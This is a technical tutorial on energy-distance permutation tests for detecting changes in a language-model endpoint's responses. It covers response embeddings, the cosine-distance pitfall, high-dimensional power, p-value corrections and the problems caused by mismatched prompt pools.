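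The size of D² has no fixed meaning, because doubling the length of every vector doubles it. Shifting or rotating all the vectors together does not change D², but rescaling individual coordinates does, so standardizing the coordinates gives a different statistic. Dividing D² by 2E‖X − Y‖ gives a ratio that does not depend on the units. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, apart from small negative estimates, and is 2/3 in the example with {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6}.

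Some authors use "energy distance" only for D, the square root of D². For a single prompt, taking the square root of a non-negative estimate does not change the order of the relabellings. For several prompts, the order can change, because summing D across prompts may rank the relabellings differently from summing D².

### Adding up the prompts

Leshin and colleagues compute the energy distance separately for each prompt and add up the results:

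$$T = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat D_j^2,$$

where m is the number of prompts. The alternative is to pool all the responses and compute one distance. But with 25 prompts, 96% of the cross pairs would then compare responses to different prompts, such as a limerick with a date of birth. These distances are large and mostly reflect the prompts.

The plain sum has a weakness of its own. Chance variation in a prompt's estimate is proportional to the typical distance between its responses, so prompts with widely varying responses contribute most of the noise. Suppose that for an unchanged endpoint, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.01 for each of 24 factual prompts and 0.10 for one prompt that asks for a story. The standard deviation of the sum is

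$$\sqrt{24 \times 0.01^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.111,$$

and the story prompt accounts for 81% of the variance. If an update adds 0.005 to the energy distance of every factual prompt, the sum rises by 0.12, only about 1.1 standard deviations. Without the story prompt, the same change would be about 2.4 standard deviations. A single noisy prompt can therefore hide a change that affects all the others. It does not cause extra false alarms, because the relabelled totals contain the same noise.

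The tester can reduce this problem by dividing each prompt's energy distance by the mean distance among all its responses, old and new. Relabelling does not change this divisor. A divisor based on the reference responses alone would depend on the labels, so the tester would have to recompute it for each relabelling. If all the responses to a prompt are identical, the divisor is zero, and the tester should set that prompt's scaled distance to zero.

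In the example, rescaling brings the change in the factual prompts back to about 2.4 standard deviations if the noise is proportional to the mean distance. But if an update mainly affects how the endpoint writes stories, rescaling reduces the weight of the one prompt that would have revealed it. The tester should choose the weights before seeing the new responses. Leshin and colleagues ask for responses of only a few tokens, which probably limits the differences in noise between prompts.

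### How to represent a response

The energy distance can only detect differences that remain after the text is converted to vectors. Sentence embeddings are the usual choice for free text because they place differently worded sentences with the same meaning close together. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) want their test to treat, for example, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" as equivalent. They acknowledge that a result of "no change" therefore applies only to differences the similarity measure detects.

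Whether that is an advantage depends on the use. A doctor reading the advice may not care about the wording, but a program that expects a fixed format can fail when the wording changes. Leshin and colleagues list broken parsers among the main harms of unnoticed changes. Embeddings can also place texts close together despite a small but important difference, such as a wrong digit or a missing "not". Embedding models also accept a limited length of text, so a change near the end of a long response may not affect the vector.

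Comparing the text itself avoids these problems. Gao and colleagues' best test used a simple string comparison instead of embeddings. One such measure is the share of positions at which two responses have different tokens. It detects every change of wording but exaggerates trivial ones. "The answer is Paris" and "So the answer is Paris" differ at every position, because the extra word shifts the others by one. Any two long free-form responses differ at almost every position, even when they come from the same endpoint, so a change to the model can increase the distance only slightly.

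The share of differing positions can also miss changes in which tokens appear together. It is an average of 0-or-1 distances, one for each position, so D² depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose an endpoint used to answer "Yes, gladly" or "No, sorry" equally often, and now answers "Yes, sorry" or "No, gladly" equally often. Each word is as frequent at its position as before, so D² is zero, although every response has changed. Taking the square root of the share for each pair of responses, before averaging over pairs, solves this. The square root is proportional to the Euclidean distance between vectors with one coordinate for each possible token at each position, so the guarantee for Euclidean distance applies.

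Categories are often enough for multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no answers and refusals. They make the energy distance easy to interpret, since it is the sum of the squared changes in each category's frequency. However, they hide differences between responses in the same category. A tester who had recorded only "prime" or "composite" for GPT-4 in 2023 would have missed that its responses had become far shorter. A tester who stores the raw text can analyze it in several ways, but running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm unless the threshold accounts for this.

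### The trap in cosine distance

Cosine similarity is the standard way to compare embeddings. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, and cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Many embedding models produce vectors of length 1, and for those vectors

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,x\cdot y = 2\,(1-\cos(x,y)).$$

Cosine distance is therefore half the *squared* Euclidean distance. The square makes a large difference. Write μ_X and μ_Y for the average reference vector and the average new vector. Because the responses are independent, the average of X · Y is μ_X · μ_Y, and the average of X · X′ is ‖μ_X‖². Using cosine distance in the definition gives

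$$D^2_{\cos} = 2(1-\mu_X\cdot\mu_Y) - (1-\|\mu_X\|^2) - (1-\|\mu_Y\|^2) = \|\mu_X-\mu_Y\|^2.$$

The statistic is now the squared distance between two averages, so it misses any change in the spread of the responses that leaves the average unchanged. Cosine distance ignores vector length, so if the original vectors don't have length 1, the same result holds for the averages of the vectors rescaled to length 1.

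Suppose the reference responses to a prompt are split equally between the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and the new ones between (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). All four vectors have length 1, and both samples have the average (0.8, 0, 0). The endpoint has replaced both of its answers, but D² is zero with cosine distance and about 0.50 with Euclidean distance. A tester might also want to detect a loss of variety. If the endpoint used to give all four answers equally often and now gives only the first two, D² is again zero with cosine distance and 0.12 with Euclidean distance.

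Some changes in spread move the average. For vectors of length 1, the mean squared distance from the average μ is 1 − ‖μ‖², so if the responses become more scattered overall, the average vector gets shorter and the cosine version detects the change. The cosine version does not detect a change in the directions in which the responses vary, or in how they cluster, if the overall amount of variation stays the same.

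In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) measure how much a model's responses change when one word of the prompt is replaced by a near-synonym. Their published energy-distance function uses cosine distance by default. They found that cosine, L1 and Euclidean distance ranked the words similarly, and concluded that users can choose any of them. That conclusion is too broad for endpoint testing. Replacing a word may mostly shift the average response, which all three distances detect. The comparison does not cover changes that leave the average in place, and for those the results must differ. Users of the code can fix this by passing "euclidean" instead of "cosine".

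The same paper's written formula for the energy distance also uses a similarity function, while its code uses a distance. Putting cosine similarity into the formula reverses the sign and gives −‖μ_X − μ_Y‖². Large changes would then produce very low values, and a test that rejects only for high values would miss them.

Some tests can use cosine similarity without a problem. In their paper on auditing robustness, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the whole distribution of cosine similarities within the reference sample with the distribution across samples. When the endpoint replaces both of its answers, the similarities within the reference sample are 1 or 0.28, while all those across samples are 0.64. The two distributions have the same average but are clearly different.

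### The relation to maximum mean discrepancy

Machine-learning researchers developed a similar family of tests based on *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). An MMD starts from a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two observations are, and its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E\,k(X,X') + E\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,E\,k(X,Y).$$

This has the form of the energy distance with the signs reversed, as one would expect when similarity takes the place of distance. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, made the connection exact. They fix any point z₀ and define the kernel

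$$k(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x-z_0\| + \|y-z_0\| - \|x-y\|\big).$$

When we substitute this kernel into the formula for MMD², the terms with z₀ cancel and half the energy distance remains, so D² = 2 MMD². The factor of 2 comes only from the ½ in the kernel. Stone uses the kernel −‖x − y‖, without the ½, so there D² = MMD².

The equivalence means that theorems about MMD also apply to the energy distance, and that the Euclidean distance is one choice among many. Sejdinovic and colleagues studied distances of the form ‖x − y‖^q. For any q above 0 and below 2, D² is zero only when the distributions match. At q = 2 it depends only on the averages, the same problem that cosine distance has. In their simulations, higher exponents worked better when the distributions differed in the mean of one coordinate, and lower exponents worked better for fine-grained differences. When one distribution was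 a bell curve with a rapid ripple added, an exponent of 1/3 gave almost no errors, while the usual exponent of 1 did much worse. Cosine distance may therefore be a slightly better choice for a tester who cares only about shifts in the average response.

The usual alternative is a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls with distance at a rate set by a *bandwidth*. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that the Gaussian kernel performed about as well as the energy distance at detecting a shift in the mean and clearly better at detecting a change in the variance of one coordinate, although that advantage shrank as they added coordinates. In Stone's tests on simulated numbers and images of handwritten digits, the two performed nearly identically. The energy distance has no bandwidth to choose, which is one reason Leshin and colleagues give for using it.

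### What happens in high dimensions

Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue that distance-based tests do not cope well with so many dimensions. The opposite belief was common. In a 2014 tutorial, for example, Székely claimed that a related test, which checks whether two quantities are independent, had very good power, especially in high dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues trace this belief to two confusions.

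Estimating a quantity is different from testing whether it is zero. The error in an estimate of MMD² does not grow with the number of coordinates, but the true value can shrink toward zero as coordinates are added, until the same error is large enough to hide it.

The other confusion concerns the simulations behind the belief. If two distributions differ by 1 in the mean of every coordinate, each new coordinate adds evidence, so they become easier to tell apart as the dimension grows. Reddi and colleagues propose instead keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant, which is a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. In the example, it stays constant if the means differ in only one coordinate. With the divergence held constant, power fell with dimension in all their simulations, and removing the self-pairs made no visible difference.

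Their two-sample simulations used Gaussian and Laplace kernels, not the energy distance, but a short calculation gives a similar result. Suppose the responses have d independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance σ², and an update shifts the mean of one coordinate by δ. When d is large, almost all pairs of responses are about σ√(2d) apart, and the shift changes the cross distance only slightly. The result is

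$$D^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{2d}}, \qquad \text{noise} \approx \frac{c\,\sigma}{n}, \qquad \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \propto \frac{n\,\delta^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt d},$$

with n responses in each sample and a constant c. Going from 15 coordinates to 1,500 cuts the ratio by a factor of ten, and the tester would need ten times as many responses to make up for it. Comparing only the averages does not help, since the ratio for ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² falls at the same rate.

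When nearly all distances are close to one value, the square root in the Euclidean distance is almost linear over their range, so the statistic behaves much like one based on squared distances. It still responds to a change in the average or in the total variance, but it has little power against other changes, so it partly shares the weakness of cosine distance. A tester can check for this problem by plotting the distances between the responses to one prompt and looking for a narrow peak far from zero.

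The effect is probably weaker in real embeddings than in this model. Responses to a single prompt tend to vary in a limited number of directions, and coordinates that barely vary add little noise. Stone recommends comparing images by features from a trained neural network, because a difference confined to a few raw coordinates is hard to detect among the rest. However, those features may omit what changed. Stone's test did detect small amounts of noise in 784-pixel images, but each sample had 2,048 images and the noise affected every pixel.

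The theory is incomplete. Reddi and colleagues call their work a first step, and *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still describes the behavior of these tests in high dimensions as largely unexplored. It also reports that an independence test by Székely and Rizzo has only trivial power in high dimensions when the coordinates are uncorrelated but depend on each other nonlinearly. The energy distance has a similar problem, since differences in averages remain detectable but more complex differences become harder to detect.

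### Computing cost

Computing all pairwise distances takes time proportional to the square of the number of responses, multiplied by the number of coordinates. This takes little time in endpoint testing, because the test compares only responses to the same prompt. With 25 prompts and ten responses per prompt in each sample, there are 190 pairs for each prompt and 4,750 in all. Pooling the prompts would require 124,750 pairs. Collecting and embedding the responses takes far longer than either calculation.

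Székely and Rizzo suggested computing the distances once and looking them up for each relabelling, since relabelling doesn't change them. Chaibub Neto replaces the single table for the pooled responses with three smaller ones, one for distances between the samples and one for distances within each sample. With equal samples, this saves a quarter of the calculation. But because the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, a program can compute each pair only once. The split then saves nothing, because both layouts contain the same pairs.

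For very large samples, such as a stored set with thousands of responses to one prompt, Stone can select some responses as *landmarks* and compute only the distances between the landmarks and all the responses. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of responses. To keep the test valid, Stone swaps labels among the landmarks and among the remaining responses, but never between a landmark and a non-landmark.

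The shortcut reduces power somewhat. In Stone's test with 8,192 images, using 512 landmarks made the calculation nearly ten times faster with almost no loss of power. With only eight landmarks, the test still rejected the null hypothesis once the added noise reached 35% of the maximum level tried. Few endpoint tests need the shortcut, since comparing two samples of 2,048 images with the full method took about 0.008 seconds on a graphics card.

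## Obtaining a p-value by permutation

An energy distance of 0.08 can be routine for one unchanged endpoint and rare for another. Suppose one endpoint answers a question with "yes" half the time and another does so 99% of the time, and we compare ten responses from each with ten later ones from the same endpoint. With 0-or-1 distances and self-pairs included, the energy distance is 0.08 when the two "yes" counts differ by two. Chance alone produces a gap of two or more in 50% of comparisons for the first endpoint and 0.8% for the second, so no single cut-off suits both. Stone also notes that the energy distance between two finite samples has no reference scale, and uses a permutation test to supply one.

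Theory does not provide a usable cut-off either. *Testing for the Equality of two Distributions on High Dimensional Object Spaces* (2017) multiplies the energy distance by n_x n_y/(n_x + n_y) to keep its typical size stable as the samples grow. It credits Székely and Rizzo with deriving the limiting distribution. According to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), the limit is a quadratic form (in effect, a weighted sum of squared normal variables) with unspecified constants. They depend on the endpoint's output distribution, which the tester does not know.

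Chaibub Neto reviews several ways to approximate the null distribution. Fitting a standard curve to it is a heuristic without a guarantee. Bounds that hold for every distribution are so conservative that the test loses much of its power. Estimating the constants from the data works in the limit of large samples, but that gives little assurance with ten responses per prompt.

A tester can also simulate the null distribution by repeatedly sampling the reference model. Gao and colleagues did this in their main experiments, with 1,000 simulated comparisons. With 250 responses per sample, drawing fresh responses for every comparison would take 500,000 requests. The method is impossible if the reference is last month's endpoint, because the tester can no longer sample it. A permutation test reuses the responses the tester already has. Rauba and colleagues chose it for that reason, since calls to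 the model are usually the largest cost of an audit.

### The algorithm for a fixed prompt set

1. For each prompt, pool the reference and new responses and compute the distances between all pairs.
2. Compute each prompt's energy distance using the real labels, and add up the results to get the observed total T.
3. Within each prompt's pool, assign the label "reference" at random to as many responses as the real reference sample has, and label the rest "new". Recompute the total.
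4. Repeat step 3 N times and count the number b of totals that are at least as large as T.
5. Report

$$p = \frac{1+b}{N+1}.$$

Leshin and colleagues split the responses to each prompt in this way, although they describe the final formula differently. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, use the same shuffling to check which model an endpoint is running. They record which of several equivalent tools a model calls, such as one of three calendar programs, and add up the squared differences between the two samples in how often each tool was chosen. Apart from a constant factor, this is the energy distance when the distance between two choices is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. With 20 prompt templates and 50 choices per template, their test never rejected in 36 comparisons of a model with itself. A test with a false positive rate of exactly 5% would produce no rejections about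 16% of the time, so the result is consistent with correct calibration.

The tester has to shuffle responses, not the distances between them. Rauba and colleagues warn that similarity scores are not exchangeable because they are correlated. One unusual response affects every score that involves it. Shuffling distances can make the p-value far too small. For example, the samples {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6} have 15 pairwise distances, nine of them between the samples. Only 3 of the 5,005 ways to choose nine distances as the between-sample ones give an energy distance at least as large as the observed one. The apparent p-value is therefore 0.0006, while the correct value is 0.10.

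Any processing that uses the labels must also be repeated for every relabelling. If a tester drops the five prompts with the smallest differences before adding up the rest, the program has to find and drop the five smallest again each time. Otherwise, the selection raises the observed total relative to the relabelled totals.

### Why the p-value is valid

Let Z be all the responses, arranged by prompt and label, and let g be a relabelling within prompts. If the null hypothesis is true and the tester collected the responses independently, the responses to each prompt are exchangeable, so gZ has the same distribution as Z for every g.

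Let g₁, …, g_N be the random relabellings from step 3, and draw one more, g₀, purely for the proof. Since Z and g₀Z have the same distribution, so do the two lists

$$\big(T(Z),\,T(g_1Z),\,\ldots,\,T(g_NZ)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(T(g_0Z),\,T(g_1g_0Z),\,\ldots,\,T(g_Ng_0Z)\big).$$

Applying two within-prompt relabellings in a row is equivalent to applying one, and if either is uniformly random, so is the combination. For any given set of responses, the entries in the second list therefore come from N + 1 independent, uniformly random relabellings, which makes them exchangeable. The entries in the first list must then be exchangeable too, so the observed total is no more likely than any other entry to be among the largest.

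The p-value is at most τ only if no more than k = ⌊τ(N + 1)⌋ entries, including the observed total itself, are as large as the observed total. At most k of the N + 1 entries can meet that condition, so

$$\Pr(p \le \tau) \le \frac{k}{N+1} \le \tau.$$

The proof requires drawing from all within-prompt relabellings. It fails if the tester discards those that are too similar to the original labelling, because applying two permitted relabellings in a row could produce a discarded one. In practice, discarding them would remove some of the largest totals and make the p-value too small.

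Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general result for what they call a *local permutation test*, which tests whether two quantities are independent among observations that share the same value of a third. In endpoint testing, the two quantities are the response and its label, and the third is the prompt. If the endpoint has not changed, the response to a given prompt is independent of its label.

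As in the basic permutation test, the tester can use any statistic, such as the largest per-prompt distance instead of the sum.

### Why the p-value should never be zero

The 1 in the numerator and the denominator counts the real labelling as one of the relabellings. Without it, the formula becomes b/N, the share of random relabellings that reach the observed total. This is an unbiased estimate of the p-value from all possible relabellings, but it is sometimes too low by chance, which leads to extra rejections.

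Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate how many. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to N, so

$$\Pr(b/N \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor N\alpha \rfloor + 1}{N+1}.$$

At a threshold of 5%, the false positive rate is 9.5% with 20 relabellings, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000. For a single test with 1,000 relabellings, the excess over 5% hardly matters.

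It matters much more in a long series of tests, because b/N is exactly zero whenever b is zero. Using all the relabellings can never give a p-value of zero, since the real labelling is among them. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 relabellings for each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none differed between the groups, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them, because zero passes every threshold. An endpoint tested hourly with 1,000 relabellings has 8,760 comparisons in a year, and about nine would give a p-value of zero even if the endpoint never changed. Some methods for combining p-values over time treat a single zero as infinite evidence.

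The uncorrected formula is still common in published descriptions. Leshin and colleagues define the p-value as the fraction of relabellings with a total at least as large as the observed one. Taken literally, that is b/N, although their software may include the correction. Stone reports that Székely and Rizzo's 2004 paper also used b/N. Wang and colleagues reject when the observed statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of 1,000 relabelled ones. This is the same as requiring b/N ≤ 0.05, so it has the 5.1% false positive rate calculated above.

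Chaibub Neto, Stone, and Rauba and colleagues all use the corrected formula. It gives p-values that are slightly too high on average, and Phipson and Smyth show that this bias is just enough to make the test valid. The unbiased estimator is b/N, although Chaibub Neto describes the corrected formula as unbiased. Phipson and Smyth trace the exact formulas to papers from the 1950s and 1960s that later researchers had largely forgotten.

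### The smallest possible p-value

With very small samples, the tester can go through every relabelling. The six numbers in {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6} can form two labelled groups of three in 20 ways:

| Energy distance | Number of splits | Example of a "reference" group |
|---|---|---|
| 5.33 | 2 | {0, 1, 2} |
| 0.89 | 2 | {0, 1, 4} |
| −0.22 | 8 | {0, 1, 5} |
| −1.33 | 8 | {0, 2, 5} |

The 20 values average exactly zero, as they should for the unbiased version of the statistic. Two splits reach the maximum, the real one and the same split with the samples swapped, so that {4, 5, 6} is the reference. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. With three responses in each sample, it can't be any lower, however far the new responses are from the reference responses.

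A second prompt with the same responses lowers the limit considerably. There are then 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of splits, and 2 × 2 = 4 of them reach the maximum total, so the p-value is 0.01. For m prompts with n responses each in both samples, the smallest possible p-value is

$$\left(\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}\right)^{m}.$$

With two responses per prompt in each sample, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3 for one prompt and 0.037 for three. With ten responses per prompt in each sample, it is about 0.00001 for a single prompt.

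If the samples have different sizes, the mirror image is not a permitted split, so the numerator of the smallest possible p-value is 1 instead of 2. For one prompt with 50 reference responses and three new ones, that minimum can be as low as 1/23,426. Stone considers a single new observation against 128 reference observations, where the p-value cannot fall below 1/129, or about 0.008, however unusual the new observation is.

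Most endpoint tests have far too many relabellings to list. With 25 prompts and ten responses per prompt in each sample, there are more than 10¹³¹. *A new test for the multivariate two-sample problem* describes an early energy test that, like current ones, defines the null distribution by all possible splits and estimates it from a random sample of them.

### Shuffling across prompts

Shuffling the labels across the pooled responses from all prompts is simpler, but it usually reduces the test's power when both samples use the same fixed prompts.

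Suppose each sample contains five responses to each of two prompts. Prompt B always gets the response 0. Prompt A gets five 1s in the reference sample, but one 1 and four 0s in the new sample. There are 252 ways to choose which five of prompt A's ten responses to label "reference". In 12 of them, the 1s split five to one in either direction, as unevenly as in the actual samples, so p = 12/252 = 0.048. Prompt B doesn't change the p-value because relabelling identical responses has no effect.

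If the tester instead computes one energy distance between all ten reference responses and all ten new ones, and shuffles all 20 together, the p-value rises to 0.141. A relabelled "reference" sample can now contain eight responses to prompt A and two to prompt B, or the reverse, whereas the real samples both have the same mix of prompts. Since only prompt A produces 1s, these changes in the mix raise the standard deviation of the number of 1s in the relabelled sample from 0.82 to 1.05. The real reference sample has five 1s, while three would be expected. That difference is 2.4 standard deviations with within-prompt shuffling and 1.9 without it.

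Comparing only responses to the same prompt does not necessarily solve the problem:

| Statistic | Shuffling within prompts | Shuffling everything |
|---|---|---|
| One energy distance for all responses | 0.048 | 0.141 |
| Same-prompt pairs only, with a fixed divisor | 0.048 | 0.120 |
| Separate energy distance for each prompt, then summed | 0.048 | 0.024 |

The middle row follows the form of Gao and colleagues' statistic, with similarity equal to 1 for identical responses to the same prompt and 0 for all other pairs. The bottom row is the most worrying because its p-value is too low. Shuffling all the responses together often gives prompt A unequal groups, such as four responses and six. In this example, extreme differences are rarer in those groups than in the real five-and-five design, so the program reports 0.024 for a result that an unchanged endpoint with these pooled responses would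 produce 4.8% of the time. Unrestricted shuffling of a fixed prompt set can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed changes.

Unrestricted shuffling is valid when the tester draws every prompt in both samples independently from the same distribution, π. If the endpoint has not changed, every prompt-response pair then has the distribution π(x)P(y | x), and all the pairs are exchangeable. This holds, for example, for random draws from a chatbot's traffic in two different weeks, if the mix of questions stayed the same.

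Gao and colleagues' design meets this condition. They draw the prompt for every pair at random from a list of 25, so each prompt gets ten responses only on average. Their permutation procedure shuffles whole prompt-response pairs between the two samples without keeping the number of pairs per prompt constant. This procedure is valid for their design, but it is not guaranteed to be valid if a tester sends each prompt exactly ten times.

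Within-prompt shuffling is valid under both designs, because the responses to each prompt are exchangeable no matter how the tester chose the prompts. It also removes the noise from chance differences in how often each prompt occurs. It is therefore the better default when each prompt has several responses in both samples.

### Ties and nearly constant responses

Short answers and categories produce many ties between the observed total and the relabelled ones. The program has to count ties as "at least as large", or the p-value will be too small. Counting them this way makes the test conservative, so its false positive rate may be well below the nominal 5%.

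Rounding can hide ties, because two relabellings that should give the same total may differ in the last decimal place if the program adds the distances in a different order. In the example with 20 splits, the mirror image could come out slightly below the real split. The program would then count one split instead of two and report 0.05 instead of 0.10, which is enough to reject at the usual threshold. Treating totals as equal when they differ by less than a small tolerance, such as one part in a billion, prevents this.

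A prompt that nearly always gets the same response can require a surprisingly large change before it is significant on its own. Suppose all ten reference responses to a prompt are "Paris" and some of the ten new ones are "Lyon":

| "Lyon" among ten new responses | p-value for this prompt alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.033 |

If only one response is "Lyon", every relabelling puts it in one sample or the other, so all the totals are equal and the p-value is 1. This prompt alone gives a p-value below 0.05 only if at least half of the new responses change.

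Several such prompts together are much more informative than one. If 25 prompts each have two changed responses in the new sample and none in the reference sample, a random relabelling matches the observed total only if, for every prompt, both changed responses land in the same sample. This has probability 0.47²⁵, less than one in 100 million. In practice, the number of relabellings then determines the p-value.

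### How many relabellings to use

With N relabellings, the smallest p-value the corrected formula can give is 1/(N + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 relabellings. Phipson and Smyth stress that using few relabellings reduces power but does not make the test invalid. Chaibub Neto gives 100 to 1,000 as the usual number.

More relabellings also make the result more repeatable. Two runs on the same data give slightly different p-values because they draw different relabellings, and the standard deviation of this difference from the full-enumeration value is about

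$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The standard error of an estimated p-value of 0.05 is 0.022 with 99 relabellings, 0.007 with 999 and 0.002 with 9,999. PRIMER-e's *Test by permutation*, from the documentation for a statistics program, notes that p-values from separate runs with 9,999 relabellings differ only in the third decimal place.

Using 99, 999 or 9,999 relabellings is convenient because adding 1 makes 5% of the total a whole number. The false positive rate can then be exactly 5% if there are no ties. With 100 relabellings, the rate would be 5/101, or 4.95%, and the loss of power would be negligible.

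For most endpoint tests, 9,999 relabellings are practical. With 25 prompts and ten responses per prompt in each sample, they require about 47 million look-ups in the stored table of distances, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. A tester who uses a stricter threshold, for example because the test runs every hour, needs more relabellings. At a threshold of 0.0001, a test with 9,999 relabellings could reject only if no relabelled total reached the observed one.

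When few distinct relabellings exist, random draws will repeat some of them and may include the real labelling. Phipson and Smyth show that the corrected formula then gives a p-value that is slightly too high. For two groups of five, a one-sided statistic and 100 random draws that all fall below the observed value, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact p-value is 0.0080. They provide software for the exact value, but with so few relabellings the tester can list them all.

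The tester should fix the number of random relabellings, N, and the random seed before running the test. If the p-value from all relabellings is 0.06, a run with 99 random relabellings has about a 28% chance of reporting 0.05 or less. Someone who runs the test five times on the same responses with different seeds, and keeps the lowest p-value, has about an 81% chance of reporting 0.05 or less.

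## Why different prompt pools break the test

Within-prompt shuffling requires old and new responses to the same prompts, which testers do not always have. A company may rewrite its test prompts between two checks, or an auditor may have only old logs. Some methods replace their prompts by design. B3IT, for example, searches for prompts that suit a particular endpoint, and Leshin and colleagues note that it may have to search again once the endpoint has changed.

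If the two samples have different *prompt pools* (the sets or sources that the prompts come from), a permutation test can falsely indicate a change in an unchanged endpoint or miss a real change. This can happen when the test pools the responses in each sample, computes a single energy distance and shuffles all the responses together.

Prompt x has probability π₁(x) in the reference pool and π₂(x) in the new pool. The pair of prompt x and response y then has probability π₁(x)P(y | x) in the reference sample and π₂(x)Q(y | x) in the new one. The null hypothesis concerns only P and Q, but a pooled statistic also depends on π₁ and π₂.

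### An unchanged endpoint that fails the test

Suppose an endpoint answers two types of yes-or-no question. It says "yes" with probability 0.9 to any question of type A and 0.1 to any question of type B. Half of the reference pool is type A, compared with three-quarters of the new pool. The endpoint does not change, and the tester draws a fresh prompt for every response. The overall "yes" rates are

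$$\text{reference: } 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5, \qquad \text{new: } 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7.$$

If matching answers have distance 0 and different answers have distance 1, then D² = 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. An endpoint whose "yes" rate really moved between 70% and 50% would give the same value, so the distance alone can't distinguish a change in the endpoint from a difference in prompt pools.

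The responses are not exchangeable. For one reference response and one new response, the probability that the reference is "yes" and the new one is "no" is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while the probability of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Exchangeability requires these probabilities to be equal.

*Density Ratio Permutation Tests with connections to distributional shifts* (Bordino and Berrett, 2025) studies this failure in terms of the *density ratio* r(x) = π₂(x)/π₁(x), which is a prompt's probability in the new pool divided by its probability in the reference pool. Ordinary shuffling is valid when this ratio is the same for every prompt. Here it is 1.5 for type A and 0.5 for type B. If each sample contains one prompt and the two prompts are of different types, the type A prompt is in the new sample three times out of four, but ordinary shuffling puts it there half the time.

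Shuffling the responses would still be valid if the endpoint answered both types of prompt with the same "yes" rate, because the mix of types would then not affect the responses. But the tester would need to know this in advance, and equal rates are unlikely for prompts on different subjects.

More data makes the false alarm more likely. These are the approximate false positive rates of the pooled test in the example, at the 5% level:

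| Responses in each sample | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 23% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 200 | 98% |
| 400 | over 99.9% |

After shuffling, both groups have a "yes" rate of about 60%, so the relabelled distances shrink toward zero as the samples grow. With self-pairs included, about 95% of them are below 0.04 when each sample has 100 responses, and below 0.0004 when each has 10,000. The observed distance stays near 0.08. The energy distance is zero only when two distributions match, which is normally its main advantage, but here it means that the test will reject once the samples are large enough.

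If the difference between the pools is smaller, the same problem appears at larger sample sizes. If the new pool were 55% type A instead of 75%, the "yes" rates would be 50% and 54%, and the false positive rate would reach 80% at about 2,450 responses per sample.

Prompt pools can break the test even when they cover the same subject. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that were nearly identical, one with "RA Fisher" and the other with "R.A. Fisher". The model answered "yes" about 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other. They collected 168,700 responses to each wording, but about 210 to each would be enough for a test to reject four times out of five.

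Rauba and colleagues use this sensitivity to find out which words of a prompt matter. But for someone monitoring an endpoint, a rejection caused by the wording of the prompts is a false alarm.

### A changed endpoint that passes the test

Now suppose an update lowers the "yes" rate on type A from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises it on type B from 0.1 to 0.2. With the new pool, the overall rate is

$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.5,$$

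exactly the reference rate. The pooled energy distance is zero, so the test rejects about 5% of the time, however many responses the tester collects. Separate comparisons would show energy distances of 0.18 for type A and 0.02 for type B.

The difference between the overall "yes" rates is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_x \pi_2(x)\,\big[Q(\text{yes}\mid x)-P(\text{yes}\mid x)\big]}_{\text{from the endpoint}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x \big[\pi_2(x)-\pi_1(x)\big]\,P(\text{yes}\mid x)}_{\text{from the prompts}}.$$

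When the endpoint is unchanged, it contributes 0 to the difference and the prompt pools contribute +0.2. After the update, the endpoint contributes −0.2, which cancels the +0.2 from the pools. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation is more likely and also reduces the test's power. The two parts can also have the same sign, which makes a small change in the endpoint look large.

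A tester might try to solve this by treating each prompt and its response as one observation. In the example, it is enough to record the type with the answer, which gives four categories:

| Type and answer | Reference | New, endpoint unchanged | New, endpoint changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, yes | 0.450 | 0.675 | 0.450 |
| A, no | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.300 |
| B, yes | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| B, no | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.200 |
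| Energy distance from the reference | 0 | 0.103 | 0.125 |

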